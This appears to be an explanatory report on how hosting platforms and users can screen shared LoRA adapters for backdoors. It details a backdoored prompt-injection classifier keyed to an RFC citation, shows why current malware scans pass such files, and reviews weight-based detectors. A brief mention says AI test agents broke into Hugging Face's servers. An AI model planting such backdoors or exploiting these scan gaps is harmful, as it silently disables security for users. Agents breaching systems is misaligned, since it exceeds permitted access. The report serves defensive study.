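# Screening shared model adapters for backdoors: what hosting platforms and users can check

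## Adapters, backdoors and who does the screening

An adapter is a small file of trained weights that changes how a large language or image model behaves when someone loads the two together. A company or research group publishes the large model, called the base model, and other people train adapters for it, for example to draw one illustrator's characters or sort a firm's support messages. They share the files on well-known public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for image models.

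Almost anyone can upload an adapter, and an uploader can train a backdoor into it. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a word, phrase or pattern. The hosting platform and the person who downloads the adapter can each check for a backdoor before anyone uses it, but this is difficult, mainly because neither knows the trigger.

### Base models and LoRA

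A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the text's numerical representation by several large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Some of these matrices belong to attention, which moves information between words. Others belong to the feed-forward block, or MLP, which transforms each word's representation separately. Image models have similar parts, along with a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers. Retraining all the weights to change a model's behaviour generally takes several times the memory needed to hold the model, according to Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026). Training an adapter takes less memory because the developer freezes the base model and trains only a small set of extra numbers.

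Adapters usually use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a weight matrix W that turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, a full update ΔW would have d_in × d_out entries. LoRA writes the update as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, where A has r rows and d_in columns and B has d_out rows and r columns. The file stores only A and B, which have r(d_in + d_out) entries in total. On loading, the software multiplies them, usually applies a fixed scaling factor, and adds the result to W.

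With d_in = d_out = 2048 and r = 16, A and B together hold 16 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers. The full update would hold 2048 × 2048 = 4,194,304, 64 times as many.

The shared inner dimension r is the rank. The adapter can shift the layer's output in at most r independent directions, however large the entries of A and B are.

A real adapter repeats this for many matrices. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports training four adapters on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with about nine billion weights, to change the four attention matrices. The rank-16 adapter has 17,891,328 numbers, or 0.193% of the model, and doubling the rank doubles that count. At two bytes per number, the rank-16 file is about 36 megabytes, compared with about 18 gigabytes for the base model.

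Dozens of adapter techniques exist besides LoRA, but few people use them. Hugging Face found 20,834 model cards (the description pages that go with uploads) on its site that name exactly one technique, and 20,509 of them, or 98.4%, name LoRA. A check that handles only LoRA files would therefore cover nearly all the adapters people share.

### How many adapters people share

*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) put the number of LoRAs on Hugging Face at "hundreds of thousands" in February 2026. Exact counts exist only for all models together, including adapters. A crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, and Hugging Face's own models page listed 2,977,069 on 16 June. If the two counts are comparable, the site gained nearly 3,000 models a day between those dates. Hugging Face (2026) adds in its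 spring report on open source that its 13 million users increasingly make adapters and other derivatives themselves instead of only using published models.

Of the 232,164 assets that users published on Civitai between November 2022 and January 2025, 94.04%, or about 218,000, were adapters, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). That count is well over a year old, and the present number is presumably a good deal higher. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a case study by the cloud company Runpod, according to which Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs a month. This much larger figure counts adapters that people trained, many of which may never have been published.

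Downloads are spread across many adapters. *Stylus* (2024) reports that in a collection of 76,000 LoRAs from Civitai, Hugging Face and similar sites, the most popular adapter accounted for only 0.5% of all downloads. A platform that checked only a handful of popular adapters by hand would leave most downloads unscreened.

### A backdoor in a classifier

A prompt injection is text written to make an AI application obey it instead of the application's owner, such as a line in an email that tells an assistant to forward the whole inbox. One defence is a small classifier that labels each incoming text as an attack or harmless before it reaches the application. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a rank-16 LoRA that turns a small open model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, into such a classifier, and then made backdoored versions of it.

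The training set had 546 labelled prompts. Lelle copied 25 of the attacks, put the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a citation of an internet standard) in front of each copy, relabelled the copies as harmless, and added them to the set. Lelle changed nothing else.

The test set had 116 ordinary prompts, 60 of them attacks. An adapter that Lelle trained without the poisoned copies classified 95.7% of the prompts correctly and caught 55 of the 60 attacks, and the backdoored adapter had the same scores. When Lelle put the citation in front of each attack, the clean adapter let one through and the backdoored adapter let through all 60. These figures come from one training run per adapter, but 30 further runs with between 15 and 24 poisoned examples are consistent with them. The attack's average success rate rose from 31% to 94% as the number of poisoned examples increased, while average accuracy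 on ordinary prompts stayed between 94% and 97%.

A good test score therefore doesn't show that the adapter is free of a backdoor, because none of the test inputs contained the citation. Normal daily use doesn't show it either. The application's owner could see attacks blocked and harmless messages passed for months, because only people who know what the citation does are likely to put it in front of an attack.

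Guessing the trigger is not promising either. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases. Guessing is somewhat easier than that number implies, because a backdoor often responds to phrases similar to its trigger. In Lelle's tests, other RFC citations set off the backdoor 96% of the time, but citations of the same form to other bodies' standards and lists did so only 17% of the time, so a tester would still have needed to think of RFCs.

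The adapter's rank also affects attack success. At rank 8, the same 25 poisoned examples gave an average attack success of 52.8%, compared with 100% at ranks 16 and 32, with almost no difference in ordinary accuracy. A lower-rank adapter has less capacity for a backdoor, but the uploader chooses the rank.

Backdoored image adapters work in the same way. The adapter draws the advertised character until a hidden word in the prompt makes it draw a different picture. Screening is more complicated here because many honest image adapters also have an activation word, which the author tells users to type to get the advertised style or character. Training ties both activation words and triggers to particular content. The difference is whether the author disclosed the word and what it produces, and that information isn't in the weights.

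### Code in the file, behaviour in the weights

An adapter can also be dangerous in a way that has nothing to do with the model, and this depends on the file format.

Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the library most researchers use to train models, has long used it for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. To handle almost any type of object, the format lets these instructions import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs a command on the victim's computer as soon as the victim loads it, before the model runs. Recent versions of PyTorch refuse by default to call functions outside an approved list, but users can turn this protection off, and older versions don't have it on by default.

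Hugging Face developed the Safetensors format to remove this risk. The file opens with a short header that lists each matrix's name, number type, shape and position, and has room for free-text notes. The numbers in the matrices follow. The file contains no code to run, so loading it just copies the numbers into memory.

That protects the computer but does nothing about the model's behaviour. Lelle's backdoor consists of numbers in the same A and B matrices that hold the classifier's ordinary skill, and a safetensors file stores them like any others. A file scan, which checks for malicious code or known malware, can find a malicious pickle file, but it does not examine what the weights make the model do. A pickle file may also install malware while the adapter inside it works as advertised.

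Malicious code also acts on the machine that loads the file, whereas a backdoor acts only through the model's output, so its damage depends on what the user has connected the model to. In an image generator for private use, the damage may be an unwanted picture, while in Lelle's classifier it is a vulnerability in a security system.

### What the platform has and what the downloader has

Hosting platforms and users both have the adapter's weights. In most cases they also have the base model, which its publisher distributes openly and anyone can verify by its hash, a digital fingerprint of the file. Their positions otherwise differ a good deal.

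The platform holds every file, so it can compare an adapter with thousands of others. For each model, Hugging Face stores the creation date, download count, likes and tags, which often include the base model and licence (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*). The platform can also see what else an account has uploaded and when. It has enough computers to process each new upload, provided that the processing takes little compute.

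The hosting platform does not know how an adapter was made. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) points out that hubs rarely have the original training data. Attackers also do not disclose the trigger. Often the platform does not even know what the adapter is for. Only 67% of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues examined had a model card, and about 30% of the models derived from others had a card whose wording marks it as automatically generated.

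Training metadata stored in an adapter file is of limited help in screening for backdoors. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) reports that, of 63,288 image adapters collected from one large platform, fewer than a quarter had detailed training metadata. Another 45% came from a training program that records little more than the base model, the length of training and a single activation word. Detailed metadata can expose common ways of planting a backdoor, but an attacker can edit or delete it before uploading.

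A platform's check also has to handle adapters that vary in structure and files that are malformed. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* collected public LoRAs for a single base model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, and kept 958 after filtering. These had different ranks and changed different parts of the network. The discarded adapters included some whose matrices did not fit the base model named on the page, and some with extremely large or invalid numbers.

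People who download an adapter know what they want it to do, which helps them test it. Somebody who wants a prompt-injection classifier, for example, knows what correct answers look like and can write test prompts that resemble the application's traffic. Running the tests takes modest equipment if the model is small; Lelle did all the experiments on one desktop machine. But users have no similar adapters for comparison unless they train a clean one for the same task, and they know nothing about the uploader beyond the public page. Most users do not check at all and choose adapters by preview images, titles and community ratings. *Customization under Fire* concludes that they have no practical means of inspecting safety.

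### Counting hits and false alarms

A backdoor check typically gives each adapter a score, and whoever runs the check picks a threshold, the score at or above which the check flags an adapter. Some flags will be right and some wrong. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, offer a convenient example. Their check for image adapters measures how strongly an adapter changes the model's response to each token in its vocabulary. They tried it on 840 adapters that they had backdoored with published attacks and on 840 popular public adapters that they took to be benign. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

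| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 811 | 29 | 840 |
| Benign | 92 | 748 | 840 |
| Total | 903 | 777 | 1,680 |

The check flagged 811 of 840 backdoored adapters, a true positive rate of 96.55%. It also flagged 92 of 840 benign adapters, a false positive rate of 10.95%.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Liu and Zhang set theirs from a reference set of 200 adapters believed to be benign, which the check uses to establish what is normal. They chose the score that 90% of these adapters fell below, so they could expect a false positive rate of about one in ten. When they raised the threshold to the score that 95% fell below, the check flagged 44 benign adapters instead of 92, but caught only 708 of the backdoored ones. A screener who has examples of benign and backdoored adapters can set the threshold from the scores of both. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues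 place it a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest backdoored score, when there is a gap between the two.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Liu and Zhang report an AUC of 0.96. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a check with a high AUC can still fail if its threshold is set badly. One of Lelle's checks had an AUC of 1 at each of three ranks, yet the threshold that worked at rank 16 flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

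Precision is the share of flagged adapters that are backdoored. In the table it is 811 of 903, or about 90%. That figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all adapters that are backdoored, which Liu and Zhang set at one half by using equal numbers of backdoored and clean adapters. Nobody knows the base rate on Hugging Face or Civitai, but it is surely far below one half, and at a low base rate most of the adapters flagged by the same check would be clean.

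## What hosting platforms scan for today

Hosting platforms scan uploaded files. Hugging Face runs three scans of its own and shows results from three outside companies, Protect AI, JFrog and VirusTotal. All six look for malicious code, known malware or leaked passwords. A backdoor in an adapter's weights is none of these, so a backdoored adapter can pass every scan.

### Hugging Face's own scans

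Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder that also holds the model's description and any scripts. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit (an upload or change to the repository) triggers a scan with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. ClamAV checks each file's bytes for signatures, which are patterns from known malware.

Visitors see an "ok" or "infected" badge beside each scanned file. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, which can take a few minutes, or the scan may have failed. If any file in the repository is unsafe, visitors also see a warning, which disappears once the owner removes the file.

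The antivirus program ClamAV was originally a poor defence against malicious pickle files, which can run code when loaded, and Hugging Face's documentation used to warn that it didn't cover them. Cisco, whose Talos security group develops ClamAV, has since released an update that recognises dangerous loading instructions in common model formats such as .pt and .pkl. Cisco says the check takes milliseconds per file.

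The second scan, picklescan, applies only to pickle files. The third uses TruffleHog to search new and modified files for passwords and access keys left in by mistake. When TruffleHog finds a key, it tries it with the service it belongs to, and Hugging Face emails the uploader only if the key works. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* does not mention a label showing visitors the result.

### How a pickle scanner works

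According to Hugging Face, three of the instructions a pickle file can contain matter for security. GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL import a function by name, and REDUCE calls it. Hugging Face's example file imports Python's exec function, which runs text as code, and passes it a line that prints a taunt. Loading the file prints the taunt and then returns the expected data. An attacker would replace the print line with harmful code.

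The scanner looks for such a call without loading the file:

1. It breaks the file into its separate instructions, using a standard Python module that lists instructions without carrying them out.
2. It collects the name of every function and class that the instructions import.
3. It compares those names with lists of safe and unsafe imports.

Hugging Face then displays the imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

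Scanning a pickle file's imports works because the file can't define its own functions and can only refer to ones that exist elsewhere. An attacker who wants to run a command therefore has to import something that will run it, and a scanner can find that import in the file.

One weakness of this method is that an imported name shows only what a file could do, and many functions have both legitimate and malicious uses. For example, getattr fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a function that runs system commands, but ordinary image-recognition models use it to fetch the function that processes an image.

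JFrog (2025) examined all the Hugging Face models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% of them were false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in a high figure, but *Detecting AI Pickling* provides independent evidence of the same problem. It tested four inspection tools on clean and deliberately poisoned files. The tools could detect the injected code, but some also flagged too many harmless models.

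Pickle scanners also miss some malicious files. In 2025, JFrog and Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* both disclosed weaknesses that had let such files past common scanners. Hugging Face warns that its scan is "not 100% foolproof", that it maintains its import lists on a best-effort basis, and that users remain responsible for checking what they load.

### The outside scanners

Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, has checked files in Hugging Face's public repositories since October 2024. It covers pickle files, Keras files (a model format that can include Python code) and several other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. Visitors see an alert on the model's page and can open a fuller report.

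By 1 April 2025, Protect AI's Guardian scanner had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Few of these are likely to be attacks, because Protect AI treats any code that runs when a model loads as unsafe, whatever its purpose, since attackers can make a harmful script look innocent.

Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models*, a Guardian report on a repository of test files, groups its findings into deserialization threats (code that runs on loading), backdoor threats and runtime threats. The backdoor checks that Protect AI describes look for architectural backdoors, which are operations added to a model's computation graph that respond to a trigger. The graph is the list of operations that turn an input into an output. Formats such as TensorFlow's SavedModel and ONNX store it along with the weights, so a scanner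 can inspect it for added operations. This check doesn't work on a LoRA in safetensors format, because the file contains matrices and no graph. The software that runs the base model supplies the operations.

JFrog's scanner also looks for code, but tries to work out what the code does. It extracts the code from a model file, translates it back into readable form and examines how it uses each function, so it can clear a model that uses getattr only to fetch its own image-processing function. Visitors see the verdict among the file's other scan results, with a link to an explanation. JFrog's approach explains some of the disagreement between labels on the same page. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* cautions that Hugging Face marks some harmless models as dangerous and leaves some malicious ones unmarked. The document's list of file types that JFrog scans omits Safetensors but includes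 PyTorch, pickle, Keras's H5 and GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers.

Hugging Face began working with VirusTotal, a service that collects malware reports from many antivirus programs, on 22 October 2025. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) describes more than 2.2 million public repositories as "continuously scanned". When someone opens a repository or file page, Hugging Face looks up each file's hash in VirusTotal's database, without sending the file itself. If VirusTotal has analysed an identical file before, the visitor sees whether the result was clean or malicious, sometimes with the number of detections.

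A new adapter will normally have a new hash, so VirusTotal will have no record of it unless somebody has submitted a copy. Even then, the analysis concerns code. VirusTotal (2025) lists "hidden backdoors" among the risks of shared models, but the tools it mentions are a language model that explains code and three scanners that look for unsafe loading instructions.

Visitors may therefore see conflicting verdicts. Promptfoo's *Open Sourcing ModelAudit* gives an example from a small model for reading handwritten digits. VirusTotal, JFrog and ModelScan (Protect AI's open-source scanner) reported no issue with one of its pickle files, ClamAV marked it suspicious, and picklescan listed suspicious imports as informational. Promptfoo's own scanner rated the file critical. Promptfoo was promoting that scanner, so its rating isn't neutral evidence of which verdict was right, but the disagreement is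 plausible given how differently the tools treat code.

### Changes since the VirusTotal partnership

In July 2026, the security menu beside Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page listed documentation for malware, pickle and secrets scanning, and for Protect AI and JFrog. It had no entry for checks on model weights or behaviour.

Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, two months after OpenAI's test agents broke into the platform's servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised engineers and money to strengthen the platform's infrastructure, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Acquires Hugging Face for US$12.93B Post-Breach* (2026). His promise concerned the security of Hugging Face's own servers and included no new scan of uploaded models. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's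 *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

Hugging Face has also launched a security service, Nightwatch, in response to the July attack. It monitors what a paying company's employees do on the platform (Clubic, *Après l'attaque par des agents IA, Hugging Face a lancé un redoutable agent de sécurité*) and raises an alert when, for example, an account makes a private dataset public from an unexpected country. Nightwatch doesn't examine adapters, but it might help a company notice that someone had stolen an account and replaced one of the company's adapters.

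### Malicious files found so far

The malicious uploads that security companies have reported on Hugging Face mostly attack the computer that loads or runs them. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the site hosted hundreds of models that could run code on a downloader's computer. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two earlier models in which the security firm ReversingLabs found code that opened remote access to the victim's computer. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a technique than an active attack.

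Some attacks don't involve the model weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware found in trending Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release, copied its description almost word for word, and included a Python script that downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows machines.

These counts don't indicate how many adapters have backdoors in their weights, because the scanners searched for code and would have passed a backdoored safetensors file. But the counts show that attackers consider model-sharing sites worth the effort, and that some take care to make an upload look legitimate.

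### Civitai and Arc en Ciel

Civitai's developer documentation describes several operations on a model file, including *ModelClamScan*, which runs ClamAV on it, and *ModelHash*, which computes SHA-256 and other standard hashes. Hashes let a user confirm that a download is complete and unaltered, and they let a site recognise a copy of a file it has already removed. They don't help with a new file, since altering a single weight changes the hash.

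Civitai's *ModelParseMetadata* extracts the training metadata and other notes in the header of a safetensors file. Uploaders can edit this information, but it is still useful because a screener who tests an image adapter by running it needs to know which base model to load and which trigger words the author has disclosed.

Arc en Ciel, a smaller site for sharing generative models, reported in *Model Safety & Download Verification*, updated on 5 October 2026, that it had marked all 16,064 of its downloadable files CLEAN. Of these, 15,976 were safetensors files, and none used a format that can contain pickle instructions.

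Arc en Ciel delivers a file only if its status is CLEAN. It blocks files that are waiting for a scan, files whose scan failed, and files on other sites that it hasn't checked locally. It scans pickle uploads with ClamAV and runs a restricted loading test in PyTorch, but passing both checks isn't enough to make a file available for normal download. This policy is stricter than warning visitors and letting them decide, and it removes nearly all the risk from code in pickle files. Arc en Ciel takes its figures from its own database and describes them as a transparency snapshot, not a third-party audit.

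For a safetensors file, a CLEAN result depends on two main steps. The site computes the file's SHA-256 hash and validates its structure, presumably by checking that the header is well formed and matches the data after it. Neither step loads the adapter into a base model.

### A backdoored LoRA in each scan

Lelle's prompt-injection classifier, which lets an attack through whenever a certain internet-standard citation precedes it, shows what happens to a backdoored adapter in these systems. Suppose that someone saves it as a safetensors file and uploads it. The results follow from what each scan reads:

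- **ClamAV** finds no malware signature, because the file consists of a short header and a long series of numbers. The update for model files makes no difference, since the file has no loading instructions.
- **Picklescan** has nothing to examine, because the file isn't a pickle and imports no functions.
- **TruffleHog** finds no password or access key.
- **Guardian** finds no code that runs on loading, and no computation graph in which an architectural backdoor could be present.
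- **JFrog** doesn't list safetensors among the formats it scans, and there would be no code for it to extract.
- **VirusTotal** has no record of the file's hash.
- **Civitai's operations** find no malware, compute a hash for the file and extract whatever notes the uploader left in the header.
- **Arc en Ciel** finds a well-formed safetensors file and marks it CLEAN.

A clean adapter that Lelle trained at the same rank for the same task would get the same scan results, apart from the hash. The two files contain matrices of the same shapes and differ only in the numbers, which these scans don't interpret.

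Saving the same adapter as a PyTorch pickle file instead of a safetensors file would not expose the backdoor. The scanner would list the file's imports, but these would be the few functions that any such file needs to rebuild its matrices, so the backdoored adapter would still look like the clean one.

The scans would catch malware added to an upload, but an attacker who wants to change a classifier's decisions doesn't need malware, and adding it would only make detection more likely.

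### What the labels mean

Each label is accurate about a narrow question. The table gives the most that a visitor can conclude from each.

| Label or result | Site | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| "ok" badge | Hugging Face | ClamAV found nothing in this file that it recognises as malware |
| No badge | Hugging Face | The scan is waiting, running or has failed |
| Imports listed, none highlighted | Hugging Face | The file is a pickle, and its imports didn't look suspicious to the scanner |
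| No issue from Protect AI or JFrog | Hugging Face | The scanner found no code or file-format exploit that it considers dangerous |
| Clean result from VirusTotal | Hugging Face | VirusTotal has analysed an identical file and did not classify it as malicious |
| CLEAN | Arc en Ciel | The file passed the site's configured scans and format checks |

An "ok" badge is useful evidence about malware, but it provides no information about whether a prompt-injection classifier has a hidden exception. A visitor could easily read more into the badge, particularly on a page that presents it as a security result.

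In March 2025, JFrog counted more than 28,000 Hugging Face models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. It argued that so many warnings lead people to ignore them. Users would probably also ignore a backdoor warning with a high false positive rate, and they would find it harder to check, because a reviewer can read suspicious code but can't read an adapter's weight matrices in the same way.

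### Whether any platform checks for backdoors

We found no statement that any platform checks adapters for backdoors in their weights or behaviour. We looked in Hugging Face's security documentation, accounts by Cisco, Protect AI, JFrog and VirusTotal of their work with Hugging Face, Civitai's reference entries for processing model files, and Arc en Ciel's safety page. We did not check ModelScope, a large Chinese hub, or other sites. A platform could also run such a check without announcing it, for instance to avoid helping attackers prepare.

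Platforms might have started with file scans for practical reasons. A scan for code takes milliseconds and can use the same list of dangerous functions for every upload. No such list exists for trained weights, so platforms have to infer from the numbers, or from the model's responses, that something is unusual.

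## Checks that read only the adapter's weights

A weight check has to learn from examples how backdoored adapters differ from benign ones, so researchers train adapters of both kinds, compute some numbers from each file and fit a rule that separates them. The check doesn't need the trigger, because it never runs the model. Published checks differ greatly in how much of the file they use. One computes 20 numbers per adapter, another feeds about a billion numbers to a neural network, and a third uses a single number.

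### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a check that reads an adapter's updates to the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one layer of a language model.

A rank-r update ΔW = BA is a sum of r simple channels, each of which responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction to the output. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ are the strengths of these channels. A backdoor often ties one trigger to one response, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected it to show up as one unusually strong channel. The check has six steps:

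1. **Reduce each update to a small core.** QR factorisation writes a thin matrix as a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and of length one, times a small triangular matrix R. Applying it to B and to the transpose of A gives B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, so ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ. The Q matrices don't stretch anything, so the core M = R_B R_Aᵀ has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW. At rank 16, M is only 16 × 16.
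2. **Compute five statistics for each update**, using the formulas in the table below.
3. **Join the results** for the query, key, value and output matrices in that order, which gives 20 numbers.
4. **Standardise each number** by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from the training adapters.
5. **Apply logistic regression.** The score is s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x holds the 20 standardised numbers. Training chooses the 20 weights w and the constant b so that benign adapters score near 0 and backdoored ones near 1.
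6. **Compare s with the threshold.** If the benign and backdoored validation scores overlap, so that there is no gap in which to place the threshold, the rule picks the value with the largest difference between true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | Strength of the strongest channel |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) | Overall size of the update |
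| Energy concentration | E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) | The strongest channel's share of the total |
| Entropy | H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, with πⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) | How evenly the channels share the total |
| Kurtosis | K = mean of (w − m)⁴ / (mean of (w − m)²)², over all entries w of ΔW, with mean m | How far a few entries stand out from the rest |

Size and concentration can vary independently. Take two made-up rank-4 updates, one with singular values 2, 2, 2, 2 and the other with 3.61, 1, 1, 1. Both have a Frobenius norm of 4, but the strongest channel's share (E) is 0.25 in the even update and 0.55 in the uneven one, and the entropy (H) is 1.39 and 1.19 respectively. Doubling every singular value in the even update would double its norm and leave E and H unchanged.

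### What the calculation costs

Suppose that each update has d = 2048 rows and columns and rank r = 16. Counting each addition and multiplication as one operation, the standard formulas give approximately:

| Step | Formula | One matrix | Four matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two QR factorisations | 4dr² | 2.1 million | 8.4 million |
| The core M and its singular values | a small multiple of r³ | under 0.1 million | under 0.4 million |
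| Multiplying out BA | 2d²r | 134 million | 537 million |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 6d² | 25 million | 101 million |
| Total | | about 162 million | about 650 million |

Kurtosis takes nearly 99% of the computation because it is the only statistic that needs all 4.2 million entries of ΔW. The other four come from the singular values of the small core. A processor core running ten billion operations a second, a modest speed today, would compute all 20 numbers in under a tenth of a second. Dropping kurtosis would cut this to about a thousandth of a second, but kurtosis was the best single statistic for one of the three model families in the experiments.

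### Perfect scores on 100 test adapters

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the check on three small open language models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model they trained 500 calibration adapters, 400 benign and 100 backdoored. They trained the benign adapters on eight public datasets, 50 adapters per dataset, covering instruction following, reasoning, question answering, coding and classification. For each backdoored adapter, they put one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. They used four fifths of the 500 adapters to fit the classifier and the rest to set the threshold.

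For each of the three models, the check correctly classified all 50 new benign adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones in the test set.

This is a strong result, but only for adapters like those in the calibration set. The backdoored test adapters used the same two triggers and range of poisoning rates, and the benign ones came from four of the eight calibration datasets. The benchmark description lists the backdoored adapters by trigger and poisoning rate but not by task, so differences in ordinary training data between backdoored and benign adapters may have helped the classifier. Even with no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false positive rate is nearly 6%.

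*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, listed by ICLR, appears to be an earlier version, with a nearly identical abstract. It reported 97% accuracy and a false positive rate below 2% on 500 Llama-3.2-3B adapters, 400 of them clean. If both figures cover all 500, the check made about 15 errors, at most seven of them false alarms, so it missed at least eight of the 100 backdoored adapters. The earlier abstract describes flagging adapters that deviate from normal patterns, whereas the current version trains a classifier on labelled clean and backdoored adapters, which may explain some of the improvement.

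### Adapters that change a single layer

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues apparently trained each adapter at only one layer. They describe applying a rank-16 LoRA to the four attention matrices at layer 21, and their appendix contrasts the "finetuned layer" with "non-finetuned layers". If so, each adapter changes only four matrices in the model.

Shared adapters usually change many more matrices. Lelle's prompt-injection classifiers, for example, change 196, seven in each of 28 layers.

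If only one layer is trained, everything the adapter learns, including the backdoor, has to fit into four matrices. When training can spread the same behaviour over dozens of layers, each matrix may change much less, and a single strong channel may never form.

The screener also has to decide which layer to read. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored how well benign and backdoored adapters separate, combining four measures into a number between 0 and 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 for adapters trained at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Changing the rank at layer 21 mattered less, with scores of 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. A backdoor in an early layer might therefore be hard to find even if the screener reads the right layer. Reading every layer of a 28-layer model would produce 560 numbers per adapter. With more inputs than the 500 calibration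 adapters, a classifier could easily fit accidental differences.

Finally, the check reads only attention matrices. To find which parts of one backdoored classifier caused its response to the trigger, Lelle ran it on 30 attacks preceded by the trigger while replacing some of its internal outputs with those of a clean adapter. Without any replacement, 73.3% of the attacks got through. Replacing the outputs of one MLP matrix, the one that writes the block's result, in layers 18 to 21 cut this to 3.3%. Replacing the outputs of the attention value matrix in any group of four neighbouring layers never brought it below 46.7%. The experiment compared only one clean and one backdoored adapter and didn't test the other three attention matrices. Still, it suggests that when an adapter changes both attention and MLP matrices, much of the backdoor can be in the MLP matrices, which the check doesn't read.

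### PEFTGuard: a classifier over the whole update

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024; presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025) trains a neural network on the updates themselves, so that it learns what to look for instead of using statistics chosen in advance.

They first built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters. The largest group consists of rank-256 adapters for Llama-2-7B that change the query and value matrices in every layer. Most settings (combinations of model, dataset, attack and adapter type) have 250 benign and 250 backdoored adapters. Some attacks use fixed words as the trigger, while others insert a whole sentence into the input or use a particular sentence structure, and one rewrites the input in a biblical style. The poisoning rate is always 5%.

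For each adapter, PEFTGuard computes ΔW = BA for every changed matrix and stacks the results like the colour channels of an image. ΔW has the same shape whether the rank r is 8 or 2048, so the input size doesn't depend on the rank. With two changed matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, the stack has 64 channels of 4096 × 4096 numbers. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters over its input, compresses the stack, and a few fully connected layers then classify the adapter as benign or backdoored. Without the compression, each unit in the first fully connected layer would need over a billion weights.

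Sun and colleagues report that PEFTGuard's average accuracy on Llama-2-7B LoRAs was between 98.33% and 100% across 11 combinations of dataset and attack. Its accuracy was in the same range with six other base models. They also tested four older detectors designed for complete models. On a sentiment-classification task, the best of these, MNTD, reached 88%, compared with 99% for PEFTGuard. MNTD was the only one of the four that could handle open-ended instruction following, where its accuracy was 51%, about what guessing would achieve, and PEFTGuard's was 100%.

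Each of these figures comes from a classifier trained and tested on the same base model, dataset and attack. Accuracy fell sharply when the attack changed. A classifier trained on inserted sentences reached 54.33% on rare-word triggers, and one trained on rare words reached exactly 50% on every other attack. The first classifier's AUC was still 0.851, so its scores were informative but its threshold was in the wrong place. Sun and colleagues reached between 90% and 95% on a fourth attack by training on the other three at once and averaging the weights of three classifiers.

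In one design experiment, replacing the convolution with average pooling, which takes the mean of each region of a matrix, cut accuracy on a news-classification task from 98.33% to 50%. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each region, gave 89.33%. The difference between benign and backdoored adapters therefore seems to depend on particular entries that stand out, which averaging hides. That would fit with the usefulness of kurtosis in the 20-number check.

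A classifier that reads all 64 matrices takes in 1.07 billion numbers per adapter, or about 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sun and colleagues trained on four adapters at a time, so the inputs alone would occupy around 17 gigabytes of memory at that precision. Storing 400 adapters in multiplied-out form would take about 1.7 terabytes. The alternative is to multiply them out again on each pass through the data, which takes about 34 billion operations for a rank-16 adapter and 550 billion for a rank-256 adapter, not counting the classifier's own computation.

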